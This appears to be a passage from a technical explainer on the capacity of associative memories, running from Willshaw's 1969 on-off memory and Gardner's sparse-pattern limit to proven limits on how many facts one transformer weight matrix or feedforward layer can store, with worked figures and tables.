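The classical limit may match the roughly 2 bits per parameter measured in transformers only by coincidence, because it assumes a much simpler system. For example, each output is a single yes or no, independent of the others. Birth cities can be stored in this form by giving each of the 200 cities an eight-digit binary code and training one threshold unit per digit. With 512 inputs, the eight units have 4,096 weights and can store the cities of about 1,024 people, or 1.9 bits per weight. Language models instead use argmax decoding, for which the limit must be calculated separately.

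The inputs are also fixed before training starts. In a transformer, training can change the keys too, through the embeddings and earlier layers, so the count has to include those weights.

Cover's result allows a fixed nonlinear step before the trained weights, as long as the transformed inputs are still in general position. It therefore applies to a feedforward layer with a frozen first matrix, if we read only the sign of each output. Each weight in the second matrix could store 2 bits. The two matrices are the same size, so the average over the whole layer would be 1 bit per weight. Cover's count does not apply if the first matrix is also trained.

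Gardner's limit also requires every label to be right. Allowing mistakes makes room for more patterns, although each then conveys less information. Schönsberg and colleagues studied networks whose units have graded outputs instead of just two values. For some distributions of activity with few active units, the Hebbian rule, which usually stores fewer patterns than Gardner's limit allows, stored more. It could do so because the network returned a sparser version of each pattern instead of recalling it perfectly.

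Finally, the limit of 2 bits per weight assumes weights with unlimited precision, which no physical memory has. A 16-bit number can hold well over 2 bits, so precision need not be the main obstacle. Precision is clearly the main obstacle for one-bit weights, since their limit of 0.83 bits per weight is 83% of what they could physically store.

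## Limits for memories with sparse patterns

The limit of 2 bits per weight applies to patterns in which half the units are active, but many patterns are much sparser. Feng and Brunel cite an estimate that the coding level (the fraction of units that are active) is about 1% in the human medial temporal lobe, a brain region involved in memory. Answers to factual questions are also sparse if every possible answer has its own output unit. With 200 possible birth cities, for example, one unit in 200 is active. A memory can store many more sparse patterns than dense ones, but each contains less information, and the highest possible total in bits per weight is lower.

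### A memory with on-off weights

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins described the simplest sparse memory in *Nature* in 1969. They wanted an alternative to the hologram, a photographic record that can hold many images on top of one another. Willshaw's *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971) reprints the paper with three later pieces from journals and books.

The memory has n input units and n output units, and each of the n² weights between them is off (0) or on (1). Every pattern has k active units. All weights are initially off. Storing a pair of patterns turns on the weights from every active input unit to every active output unit, and any weight already on stays on.

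To recall a pattern, we activate the k input units of its key. An output unit then becomes active if all k of them connect to it through weights that are on. The correct output units always become active, because storing the pair turned on all the weights they need. The only possible error is therefore to activate wrong units as well.

The 1969 paper gives an example with eight input units, eight output units and four pairs:

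| Active input units | Stored output | Recalled output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 |

Storing the four pairs turns on 32 of the 64 weights. The only mistake is the extra unit 3 in the top row. Unit 3 is in the output for inputs 2, 4, 6 and in the output for inputs 1, 3, 7, so its weights from all six inputs are on. These six include inputs 1, 2 and 3, although no single pair linked all three to unit 3.

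### The best fraction of weights to turn on

Suppose we store M pairs of random patterns. A given pair uses a given weight with probability (k/n)², so the weight is still off after M pairs with probability (1 − k²/n²)^M. This is very close to e^(−Mk²/n²), which makes the fraction of weights that are on

p = 1 − e^(−Mk²/n²)

A wrong output unit becomes active only if its weights from all k active inputs are on, which happens with probability p^k. There are about n wrong units, so each recall activates about n·p^k of them. Willshaw and his colleagues set the limit at one wrong unit per recall, so n·p^k = 1 and log₂ n = k·log₂(1/p).

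An output pattern is a choice of k units out of n. If n is very large, it contains about k·log₂ n bits, so the memory stores about M·k·log₂ n bits in n² weights. Replacing M and log₂ n with the expressions above leaves

bits per weight = log₂(1/p) · ln(1/(1 − p))

This formula gives the same value for p as for 1 − p and peaks at p = ½, where it equals ln 2, or 0.69 bits per weight, and k equals log₂ n. An on-off weight can hold at most one bit, so this crude rule uses 69% of the available space. Capacity stays above half its maximum as long as between 10% and 90% of the weights are on.

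The weights can hold so much because, at the optimum, few of them are shared between pairs. Half the weights are off, about 35% are on because of exactly one pair, and only 15% are on because of two or more.

### A network of 1,024 units

With n = 1,024, the best k is log₂ 1,024 = 10. Half the weights are on after ln 2 · (1,024/10)² pairs, or about 7,270. Each output pattern is a choice of 10 units out of 1,024, so it contains log₂ C(1,024, 10) ≈ 78.1 bits. All the pairs together store about 568,000 bits in 1,048,576 weights, or 0.54 bits per weight.

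This figure doesn't yet account for errors. Each of the 1,014 wrong units becomes active with probability 1/1,024, so a recall produces about one false unit on average, and only about 37% of recalls are perfect. A recall with one false unit still narrows the answer to 11 possibilities, because any of the 11 active units could be the false one. The missing information is therefore log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Averaged over all recalls, the loss is about 3 bits per pair, which lowers the total to about 0.52 bits per weight.

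The calculation also assumes that every output unit takes part in the same number of pairs. The average is 71, but some units take part in more. A unit that takes part in 88 pairs has about 58% of its weights on and is falsely active about four times as often as a typical unit. Accounting for this variation raises the average number of falsely active units per recall from 1.0 to about 1.3.

Most of the gap between 0.54 and 0.69 comes from the approximation k·log₂ n. It counts the active units as if their order mattered, but a pattern is only a set of units. This overstates the information by a fraction that shrinks as k grows, and since k grows only with the logarithm of n, the gap closes extremely slowly:

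| Number of units | Active units | Bits per weight, before subtracting errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 10 | 0.54 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 20 | 0.59 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 40 | 0.62 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) | 100 | 0.66 |

In one of the later papers that Willshaw reprinted, he and Longuet-Higgins gave a figure of 0.54 for a million units with 20 active. Their approximation slightly undercounts the bits in a pattern, and the exact count gives 0.58.

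They also calculated how much damaged keys reduce storage. If some of a key's active units are missing, the correct output units no longer reach a count of k, so the threshold has to be lowered and more incorrect units become active. To compensate, each pattern must have more active units and the memory must store fewer patterns. With a million units, a memory that has to work from 90% of each key needs 31 active units per pattern and stores 0.18 bits per weight. With only half of each key, it needs 84 and stores 0.044 bits per weight. The same figures apply if the keys are complete but the same fraction of the weights has failed.

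### More patterns, fewer bits in each

A pair of patterns with coding level f uses a fraction f² of the weights, because a weight is used only when both its input unit and its output unit are active. Halving f therefore lets the memory store about four times as many pairs with the same fraction of weights turned on. At f = 10/1,024, the on-off memory stores 7,270 pairs. A Hopfield network of the same size stores about 143 dense patterns, or about 2,048 with the best possible weights. But each dense pattern contains up to 1,024 bits, compared with 78 for each sparse one.

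In *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, Rolls and Treves (1990) explain the advantage of sparse patterns in terms of cross-talk. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so the overlap of two activity patterns is never negative. Under the plain Hebbian rule, keys avoid cross-talk entirely only if they share no active units, and at most 1/f keys can meet this condition. With a threshold on the output, the memory can tolerate some overlap, which raises the number of patterns to the order of 1/f².

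Making patterns as sparse as possible is not the best strategy, however. With very few active inputs, a wrong unit can easily reach the full count by chance, so fewer weights can be on. The table shows what happens with 1,024 units if the memory always stores as many pairs as it can with about one false unit per recall:

| Active units | Weights turned on | Pairs stored | Bits per pair | Bits per weight |
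|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 12,070 | 43 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 50% | 7,270 | 78 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 71% | 3,220 | 139 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 84% | 1,200 | 240 | 0.28 |

Going from 10 active units to 5 adds about 4,800 pairs, but the total information falls because each pair contains so much less.

### Gardner's limit for sparse patterns

The on-off memory uses one particular storage rule. To find the limit for the best possible weights, we can extend Gardner's formula for dense patterns, in which every score must exceed a margin κ. Let A(κ) be the expression in square brackets in that formula, so the limit for dense patterns is 1/A(κ) patterns per weight.

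When a unit should be active for only a fraction f of the inputs, it helps to set its threshold above zero. Call the threshold x, in units of the typical size of a score. In patterns where the unit should be active, its score has to exceed x, which amounts to a margin of x. In all other patterns the score only has to stay below x, which amounts to a margin of −x. The largest number of patterns per weight becomes

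α = 1 / [f·A(x) + (1 − f)·A(−x)]

where x takes whatever value makes α largest. Raising x makes the active patterns harder to store, because A(x) grows roughly like x². It makes the inactive ones much easier, because A(−x) shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). For small f, the best compromise is near the point where e^(−x²/2) equals f, so x² is about 2|ln f|. The inactive patterns then add little to the expression in brackets, which is approximately f·x². This gives Gardner's limit for sparse patterns:

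α ≈ 1/(2f|ln f|)

The limit in bits per weight is α times the information in one unit's value. When f is very small, that information is close to f·log₂(1/f), or f|ln f|/ln 2. Multiplying by α cancels f and |ln f| and leaves 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits per weight, which is also the limit for a single matrix storing facts.

This limit, too, applies only at extreme values. The full formula gives these results:

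| Coding level f | Patterns per weight | Bits per unit in each pattern | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.47 | 1.84 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 0.081 | 1.55 |
| 0.001 | 119 | 0.011 | 1.36 |
| 0.000001 | 51,000 | 0.000021 | 1.08 |

When 1% of units are active, the best weights can store almost ten times as many patterns as in the dense case, but about a fifth less information. Even when only one unit in a million is active, the information limit is well above 0.72 bits per weight.

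### Where the Hebbian rule catches up

The best possible weights store about 14 times as many dense patterns as the Hebbian rule does, but this gap disappears when patterns are very sparse. Tsodyks and Feigelman showed in 1988 that a slightly modified Hebbian rule stores 1/(2f|ln f|) patterns per weight, the same as Gardner's limit.

Their rule subtracts the average activity, f, from each unit's value before multiplying. The weight between units i and j is therefore proportional to the sum of (xᵢ − f)(xⱼ − f) over all stored patterns, where x is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The subtraction makes positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Otherwise, stored patterns could only raise the weights, and cross-talk would build up steadily.

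The signal and cross-talk calculation for the Hopfield network also works here. If the weights are scaled so that the signal is 1 for units that should be active and close to 0 for the rest, the cross-talk has a typical size of √(αf). With a threshold just below 1, an inactive unit crosses it by mistake with a probability of roughly e^(−1/(2αf)). This probability must be no larger than about f, or false active units would outnumber the correct ones. Setting it equal to f gives α = 1/(2f|ln f|).

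The Hebbian rule does so well because the weights only have to raise the scores of active patterns. The scores of inactive patterns usually stay below the high threshold anyway. Each unit has only about 1/(2|ln f|) active patterns per weight, and this number shrinks as patterns become sparser. With so few keys to separate, adding them up is almost as good as searching for the best weights.

However, a threshold just below 1 leaves no room for cross-talk on the units that should be active. Feng and Brunel calculated that at f = 0.02 the best threshold is only about 0.6. Capacity grows roughly with the square of the threshold, so the network stores about 36% of what the simple formula predicts. At f = 0.01, Hebbian rules still reach only about a third of the best possible capacity.

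They also found that keeping only the sign of each weight's Hebbian sum reduces capacity in the sparse limit by a factor of π/2, to 1/(πf|ln f|) patterns per weight. Each weight then stores 1/(π ln 2), or about 0.46, bits, and no other choice of two-valued weights does better in this limit. However, each weight must keep its full sum during learning and be reduced to its sign only at the end. If dense patterns arrive one at a time and the weights have only a few possible values throughout learning, a network of N units can store only about √N patterns.

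### Nadal's puzzle

The on-off memory from 1969 can store 0.69 bits, which seems to contradict the limit of 0.46 bits for two-valued weights. The gap is even wider for the stricter limit of 0.29 bits, which other researchers had calculated with Gardner's method for weights that are either off or on. Nadal had warned in 1991 that such figures were not directly comparable. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory capacity of networks with stochastic binary synapses*, worked out how the figures can be consistent.

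One difference is that Gardner's method requires the network to store every pattern without a mistake. In the example with 1,024 units, one false unit per recall adds up to over 7,000 mistakes across the whole set. For very large networks, making k slightly larger than log₂ n removes nearly all errors from any given recall while barely reducing the number of bits stored. The figure of 0.69 therefore still holds if a randomly chosen pattern has to be exactly right, but not if all of them must be right at once.

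The earlier derivation also gives the capacity under this stricter standard. In a single recall, about n units could wrongly become active. Recalling all M pairs therefore allows about M·n possible errors, and since M grows almost like n², this number grows almost like n³. Keeping the total number of errors below one requires k to be about 3·log₂ n instead of log₂ n. Tripling k reduces the number of pairs by a factor of nine but triples the bits in each, so capacity falls to a third of ln 2, or 0.23 bits per weight.

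The other difference is whether every pattern has the same number of active units. If each unit is active independently with probability f, a pattern that should have 10 active units might have 7 or 13. Weights that are only on or off cannot cancel this variation. When more inputs are active, the counts rise for both correct and incorrect output units, so no single threshold suits all patterns. In a network with a threshold of 10, a key with 9 active units recalls nothing. Giving every pattern the same number of active units raises the limit from 0.29 to 0.45 bits.

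| Weights | What must be correct | Active units per pattern | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off memory from 1969 | Any given pattern | Fixed | 0.69 |
| On-off memory from 1969 | All patterns | Fixed | 0.23 |
| Best possible on-off weights | All patterns | Fixed | 0.45 |
| Best possible on-off weights | All patterns | Varying | 0.29 |

The fair comparison is therefore between 0.23 bits for the simple rule and 0.45 bits for the best on-off weights. The simple rule stores about half as much, which Dubreuil and colleagues rightly call impressive. The figure of 0.46 for Hebbian weights rounded to two values is consistent with the 0.45 here. Their network subtracts a share of its total activity from every unit's input, which counters the variation in the number of active units.

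### Memories that forget

The on-off memory can only turn weights on, so if new patterns keep arriving, every weight eventually turns on and recall fails completely. Dubreuil and colleagues studied a rule that also turns weights off. A weight switches on with some probability when both units it connects are active, and may switch off when only one is. New patterns then gradually overwrite old ones. In very large networks, this rule stores at most 0.083 bits per weight if each pattern appears only once. Recent patterns are stored much more robustly than they need to be, which takes up room that could have kept older ones.

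Repeating each pattern many times can bring capacity close to 0.69 bits again, provided that the weights change slowly and almost never switch off. If weights switch on and off equally often, capacity is about 0.35 bits. It falls to 0.12 bits if the repeated patterns are noisy, with only 80% of the active units matching the original.

Finite networks of this kind fall far below even these limits. With 10,000 units and one presentation per pattern, the theory for infinitely large networks predicts a capacity of 70,000 patterns, but a network of this size can store at most about 7,800, counting those it has at least an even chance of recalling perfectly. Networks with between 10,000 and a million units reach only 20 to 40% of the predicted capacity. The error in the prediction shrinks roughly as ln(ln N)/ln N, and Dubreuil and colleagues found it was still large for a network of 10¹⁰⁰ units.

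Variation in the number of active units removes about half of the remaining capacity, and inhibition proportional to total activity recovers part of it. Accepting close but imperfect recall raises the number of patterns from 7,800 to 10,400, a gain much smaller than the gap to the infinite limit.

### Removing connections

A memory can store more bits per weight if it has fewer weights. Graham and Willshaw, in *Capacity and Information Efficiency of a Brain-like Associative Net*, calculated the capacity of an on-off memory with 48,000 input units, 1,440 of them active in each key, and 6,144 output units, 180 of them active in each answer. With all its weights in place, it could store 5,122 pairs before a recalled pattern contained an error. With a random 1% of the weights, it could store 694 pairs, about 14% as many.

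The keys in this network are far too dense for full connectivity. Each output unit should ideally receive log₂ 6,144, or about 12.6, active inputs, but a fully connected unit receives 1,440. At 1% connectivity it receives about 14, close to the ideal.

Graham and Willshaw reported a gain from 0.039 to 0.53 bits per weight. They counted log₂ 6,144 bits for each active output unit, which is accurate only when very few units are active. With 180 active, the exact count is about half as large, so the figures should be 0.020 and 0.27, which is still a nearly fourteenfold gain.

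When connections are missing, some output units receive more active inputs than others, so a fixed threshold no longer works for recall. For each output unit, Graham and Willshaw calculated the fraction of its connected active inputs that arrive through weights that are on, then activated the 180 units with the highest fractions. Picking a fixed number of top scorers is called winner-take-all recall, and argmax decoding is the special case with a single winner. Ranking units by the number of such inputs, rather than the fraction, gives a best efficiency about a ninth as high. When noise made 40% of a key's active units wrong, the best efficiency also fell by a factor of nine, even with a further correction for how often each output unit had taken part in storage.

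Feng and Brunel studied a network that keeps only the connections whose Hebbian sum, built up during learning, exceeds a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces the number of patterns the network can store but increases the bits stored per remaining connection, because the remaining connections have the strongest evidence behind them.

### Choosing winners

Winner-take-all recall doesn't help the on-off memory if the key is complete, because a false unit becomes active only if it reaches the maximum count, which ties it with the correct units. The method is more useful when part of the key is missing. The correct units receive input from every active unit that remains, so they have the highest count, and the network can find them even if the size of the missing part is unknown.

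*A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (Gripon, Heusel and colleagues, 2015) compared this approach with fixed thresholds in several sparse memories. These included the on-off memory, a memory that counts how many patterns have used each weight, and a memory that divides its units into blocks with only one active unit per block, so recall can select the highest-scoring unit in each. With about ln n active units per pattern, all of them store on the order of n²/(ln n)² patterns, and the design of the memory and the method of recall affect only the constant factor. In simulations that repeated the recall step several times, keeping a fixed number of top scorers worked better than keeping only the units tied for first place.

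The memory with blocks is also an extreme example of how capacity depends on the test. Suppose it has c blocks of l units and a unit needs a count of c to become active. A wrong unit cannot get a count from its own block, so each stored pattern stays unchanged when the network updates, however many others it has stored. If this were the only test, capacity would be infinite. But Gripon and colleagues prove that with c equal to ln l, once the number of stored random patterns exceeds about 2l²·ln c, a large network will almost certainly accept a random pattern that it has never stored.

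## How many facts one weight matrix can hold

A weight matrix inside a transformer outputs a list of d numbers, which argmax decoding turns into an answer. It has no separate output unit for each possible answer. Even so, the best possible matrix can store at most 0.72 bits per weight, the same limit as a memory with extremely sparse patterns.

In the standard form of the problem, each of p facts has its own key vector and its own answer vector. These 2p vectors have random, normally distributed entries and stay fixed. Only the d² weights of the matrix W can change. W stores the facts if, for every key k, the output Wk scores higher with the right answer than with any of the other p − 1 answers.

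### More facts than dimensions

A Hopfield-style network with d units can store at most 2d dense patterns, because it has to return all d numbers in each pattern correctly. Nichani and colleagues point out that choosing from a fixed list of answers is easier, and that this raises the capacity from about d to about d², ignoring logarithmic factors. An answer from a list of 10,000 contains only about 13 bits, however large d is.

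The output can be mostly cross-talk and still decode correctly. If d is 512 and the Hebbian rule stores 4,000 facts, the cross-talk is almost three times as long as the stored answer. But it points in a roughly random direction, and a random vector in 512 dimensions typically has only about 4% of its length along any particular answer. A wrong answer therefore typically scores about 0.12 above or below zero, while the right answer scores about 1.

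This works only if the vectors are not all at right angles to one another, since d dimensions have room for only d such directions. The answers also have to differ from fact to fact. If thousands of keys shared two possible answers, only the difference between the two answers' scores would matter, and that difference depends on only d numbers computed from W. The matrix could then store no more labels than a single threshold unit with d weights, which stores about 2d by Cover's count.

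### Beating the strongest rival

A typical rival is far below the right answer, but there are thousands of rivals, and the strongest one decides. With the Hebbian rule, the rivals' scores have a typical size of √p/d. The largest of p normally distributed numbers is about √(2 ln p) times their typical size, so the strongest rival scores about √(2p ln p)/d. It draws level with the right answer's score of 1 when

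p ln p / d² = 1/2

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved that this formula gives the exact limit for the best possible matrix when d is very large. Some matrix almost certainly recalls every fact if the load, p ln p/d², is below 1/2, and almost certainly none does if it is above 1/2. For d = 512, the formula allows about 13,800 facts, or 27 per dimension.

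Giorlandino and colleagues derived the same number independently. In the real problem, every key has the same p candidate answers, so the conditions are interdependent and hard to analyse. They used the replica method to solve a decoupled version, in which each key has its own separate set of competing answers.

The decoupled version also shows why p ln p is the right quantity to compare with d². A random matrix gets any one fact right with probability 1/p, so it gets all p facts right with probability 1/p^p, which is e^(−p ln p). A search over d² weights can find a matrix that would occur at random with probability as low as roughly e^(−d²), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The storage limit is therefore reached when p ln p is proportional to d².

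### The same limit as for sparse patterns

At log₂ p bits per answer, the published threshold comes to

p log₂ p / d² = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits per weight

Counting log₂ p bits per fact slightly overstates the information. Every answer belongs to exactly one key, so each known fact rules out an answer for the other keys, and the exact total is lower by about 1.44 bits per fact. This difference becomes negligible relative to log₂ p as p grows.

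The figure of 0.72 is also Gardner's limit for very sparse patterns, because the whole matrix can be treated as a single threshold unit with d² weights. The score of an answer u for a key k is a sum over these weights, each multiplied by one number from u and one from k. The p² pairs of a key and an answer are therefore the unit's inputs. The unit should output 1 for the p correct pairs and 0 for the rest, so the coding level is f = 1/p. Gardner's limit of 1/(2f|ln f|) inputs per weight then becomes p/(2 ln p), and d² weights can handle d²p/(2 ln p) inputs. Setting this equal to p² gives p ln p/d² = 1/2 again.

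The argument is not a proof, because Gardner's formula assumes independent inputs and these p² inputs come from only 2p vectors. The theorem implies that this dependence does not change the limit.

Safety margins lead to the same result. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) extends Gardner's margin formula to a model with a whole matrix of weights for each position in a sequence. For a large margin κ, the formula still allows about 1/κ² patterns per weight. To beat p rivals, the right answer needs a margin of about √(2 ln p), which allows about 1/(2 ln p) facts per weight. The required margin explains the drop from the 2 bits per weight that a threshold unit can store. A fact with more possible answers contains more bits, but it also needs a larger margin, which cancels the gain by reducing the number of facts each weight can store.

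### Where the Hebbian matrix loses facts

The first estimate used Hebbian scores, but the Hebbian matrix itself reaches a load of only 1/8, or 0.18 bits per weight, because cross-talk also disturbs the right answer's score. That score averages 1 but varies from fact to fact by about √p/d, as much as a rival's score does.

Near the limit, a fact is most likely to fail because its own score falls to about a half while one rival's score rises to a half. The probability of this for a given rival is roughly e^(−d²/4p). There are about p² key–rival pairs, so the expected number of failures is about p²·e^(−d²/4p), which tends to zero only if p ln p/d² is below 1/8. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the Hebbian matrix recalls every fact below this load, and state that the figure cannot be improved for this rule. Giorlandino and colleagues found the same value by treating the scores as independent.

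At loads between 1/8 and 1/2, the Hebbian matrix still gets most facts right. With a million facts and a load of 1/4, the same approximation predicts about 6,500 errors, or 0.65%. The share of errors shrinks towards zero as the matrix grows, so the Hebbian rule also reaches 1/2 if a vanishing share of errors is allowed, as it matches Gardner's limit for very sparse patterns. The fourfold gap comes entirely from requiring every fact to be right at once.

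### How the best matrix avoids the losses

Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with d = 150. The scores of the wrong answers had the same bell-shaped distribution at every load they tried. Training changed the scores of the right answers, which clustered closely just above the highest scores among the wrong answers. The right answers' scores spread out only when the load passed the limit.

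The variation in the right answer's score explains the factor of four between the Hebbian matrix and the best matrix. In units of a wrong answer's typical score, the right answer's Hebbian score averages d/√p. At a load of 1/2, this average is √(2 ln p), the level of the highest-scoring wrong answer, so any fact that scores much below average fails. At a load of 1/8, the average is twice as high, which leaves enough room for the variation, but doubling d/√p means storing a quarter as many facts. The best matrix removes most of the variation, so it doesn't need the higher average.

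To prove that such a matrix exists, Barnfield and colleagues build one:

- They set aside some of the d coordinates and use the Hebbian rule to store all the facts in the rest.
- They find the facts whose decoding margin is negative or too small.
- For each of these facts, they add an outer product in the reserved coordinates, scaled to make up the shortfall.

The reserved coordinates are independent of the others, and few facts need repair, so the repairs add little cross-talk. This technique works for the proof but is impractical for storing facts, because the reserved share of the coordinates, 1/(ln p)^(1/8), shrinks very slowly. For a million facts, it would still be 72%.

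Each condition requires W to make the number (u − r)·Wk positive, where k is a key, u is its right answer and r is a rival. To prove that no matrix can pass 1/2, Barnfield and colleagues show that above this limit, one can almost certainly multiply some of these numbers by positive constants, the same for every W, so that they add up to zero. Positive numbers cannot add up to zero, so no W meets all the conditions.

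### Why real matrices exceed the limit

In experiments, matrices store more facts than the formula predicts. Giorlandino and colleagues measured the largest load that training could handle for widths from 24 to 512, and it was above 1/2 at every width. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit as d grows without bound.

Part of the explanation is that √(2 ln p) overestimates the strongest rival's score. For p = 10,000 it gives 4.3 times the typical score, but the largest of 10,000 normally distributed scores averages only about 3.9 times. The relative error shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/ln p, so even a very large matrix still differs noticeably from the limit. When Giorlandino and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to infinite width, they got 0.50 ± 0.01.

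Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more accurate formula:

d² = p · (2 ln p − 3 ln ln p)

They derived it for a simpler problem, in which all p² inputs to the imagined threshold unit are independent. In their experiments with seven widths, the best-fitting coefficient was −2.97 instead of −3. The full version of Gardner's sparse formula gives similar results. For 1,000 facts, it requires a width of about 92, while the conjecture requires 90 and the limiting formula requires 118.

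The conjecture leaves out smaller terms, so it gives only rough values for the widths that language models use:

| Width d | Facts by the limiting formula | Facts by the conjecture | Bits per weight by the conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 13,800 | 20,200 | 1.10 |
| 4,096 | 628,000 | 861,000 | 1.01 |
| 16,384 | 8.4 million | 11.1 million | 0.97 |

These figures count log₂ p bits for each fact. Because no two keys share an answer, the facts contain less information than that, and the corrected figures are about 0.99, 0.94 and 0.91. For a matrix of realistic size, the limit is therefore closer to 1 bit per weight than to 0.72.

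### Settling for a shortlist

A middle layer may not need to single out the right answer, because later layers can narrow the choice. Barnfield and colleagues therefore also studied a weaker test, in which the right answer must score higher than the average of a fixed top share of its rivals, such as the top 10% or 1%. An answer that passes is guaranteed to rank within that top share.

The logarithm then disappears, and the number of facts grows in proportion to d². For any chosen share of answers, Gardner's margin formula again gives the limit, with the margin equal to the average score of those strongest rivals. The limit is 0.25 facts per weight if the shortlist contains 10% of all answers, and 0.12 if it contains 1%. Some facts can fail within these limits, but their share must shrink to zero as d grows.

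Storing more facts by accepting a longer shortlist adds little information, because each fact then provides less. Narrowing the answer to 10% of the list provides 3.3 bits per fact and narrowing it to 1% provides 6.6, but the total is about 0.82 bits per weight in both cases. As the shortlist's share of the list shrinks towards zero, the total returns to 0.72 bits per weight.

### Whether training gets there

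For a single matrix with fixed keys and answers, the usual training loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If some matrix recalls every fact, minimising this loss with a sufficiently weak penalty on large weights will find one that does. Nichani and colleagues trained d × d matrices and recorded the largest number of facts, p, that each size could recall with at least 99% accuracy. As the theory predicts, d² grew in proportion to p ln p.

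Training may still be slow if some facts are much rarer than others. In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) analysed facts whose frequency falls as a power of their rank, as word frequencies do. The first step of ordinary gradient descent adds up the facts' outer products in proportion to their frequency, so common facts outweigh rare ones. Muon, a newer training method, rescales each update so that its directions have similar strength.

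With d = 1,000 and frequencies proportional to 1/rank^1.5, one step of gradient descent stores on the order of 10 facts, while one step of Muon stores on the order of 10,000 (ignoring logarithmic factors). Muon's advantage is mostly early in training. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of the updates, both methods approach a capacity of about d² over many steps.

### Two linear layers with a narrow middle

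Without the nonlinearity, the two matrices of a feedforward layer would act as a single matrix, W = QR, where R reduces the d inputs to m numbers and Q expands them to d outputs. If m is smaller than d, W is limited to matrices whose outputs all lie in a space of m dimensions. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated the capacity of W under this restriction.

A matrix stretches some directions more than others, by amounts called its singular values. At the capacity limit, the best full matrix has the same distribution of singular values as a matrix of random numbers. With a narrow middle, the best matrix keeps only the m strongest directions. The limit falls in proportion to the sum of the remaining squared singular values, so dropping the weaker half of the directions reduces capacity by only 11%.

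| m/d | Limit on p ln p/d² | Bits per trainable weight | Bits per independent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The middle value comes from their formula, which gives 0.447, although the caption of one of their plots has 0.46. The bits are again converted from the thresholds. The two matrices have 2md trainable weights, but m² of these are redundant, and the last column leaves them out. For example, doubling every number in R and halving every number in Q changes nothing. As the middle becomes narrower still, both columns approach 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits.

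For the decoupled problem, Giorlandino and colleagues proved these limits for every ratio of m to d up to 1. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, wrote the first draft of the proof, which they checked and revised. They also proved that the original problem can reach the same limits. For m below d, nobody has ruled out that the original problem could exceed these limits, but in their experiments the two versions of the problem failed at indistinguishable loads.

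Making the middle wider than d adds weights but no capacity, because the product of the two matrices still has only d² entries. With m = 4d, as in many feedforward layers, two linear layers would have 8d² weights and store 0.09 bits per weight. A wide feedforward layer can do better only because of the nonlinearity between its matrices.

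## How many facts a feedforward layer can hold

A layer with a nonlinearity between its two matrices can store a number of facts that grows almost in proportion to its number of weights. Theorists prove this with constructions, which are explicit recipes for weights that store any chosen set of facts. Trained layers need far fewer weights than any of these constructions to store the same number of facts, so the exact limit for a nonlinear layer is still unknown.

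### The least that counting allows

By the counting argument for memories in general, a layer that stores F facts with F possible answers each needs at least F·log₂ F bits. If each of its W weights holds b bits, then

W ≥ F·log₂ F / b

A million facts contain about 20 million bits, so storing them takes at least 1.25 million weights at 16 bits each, or 10 million at 2 bits each. For a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of weights W has to grow at least as fast as F log F, where F is the number of facts, so F can grow no faster than W/log W. Garcia and colleagues call a design optimal if it reaches this growth rate. Because the growth rate ignores constant factors, one optimal design may need ten times as many weights as another.

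A counting argument also limits how low the loss can go when a memory is too small for all the facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that if the frequency of facts falls with their rank as 1/rank^α, the average loss of a memory with B bits can fall no faster than B^(1−α). With α = 1.5, halving the loss takes four times as many bits. A layer can match this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, by storing the most common facts.

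A layer that gives facts their own neurons stores far fewer facts than the bound allows, as the birth-city example showed. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) still use such a memory in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, with three neurons for each subject-answer pair, because it is easy to analyse.

### Turning overlaps into higher powers

A more efficient layer has to let facts share neurons without too much cross-talk from overlapping keys. In 512 dimensions, two random keys typically overlap by about 0.044. Squaring this number gives 0.002 and cubing it gives 0.00009, while the overlap of a key with itself stays at 1. Nichani and colleagues use the nonlinearity to produce such powers:

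- They fill the first matrix with random numbers, so neuron i responds to a random direction wᵢ.
- For each fact, with key k′ and answer u, they add a multiple of u to the output weights of every neuron. For neuron i, the multiple is h(wᵢ·k′)/m, where h is a polynomial of degree n.
- When a key k arrives, each stored answer appears in the output, multiplied by the average of h(wᵢ·k′)·σ(wᵢ·k) over all neurons.

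The polynomial h is a Hermite polynomial. Different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated when their input is normally distributed, which makes the average proportional to (k·k′)ⁿ if there are enough neurons. The output is then roughly the sum of all stored answers, each multiplied by the nth power of its key's overlap with k. When n = 1, this is the ordinary Hebbian rule.

For a million facts and d = 512, the cross-talk on a wrong answer's score has a typical size of about 2 when n = 1, which exceeds the right answer's score of 1. It drops to about 0.15 when n = 2 and about 0.015 when n = 3.

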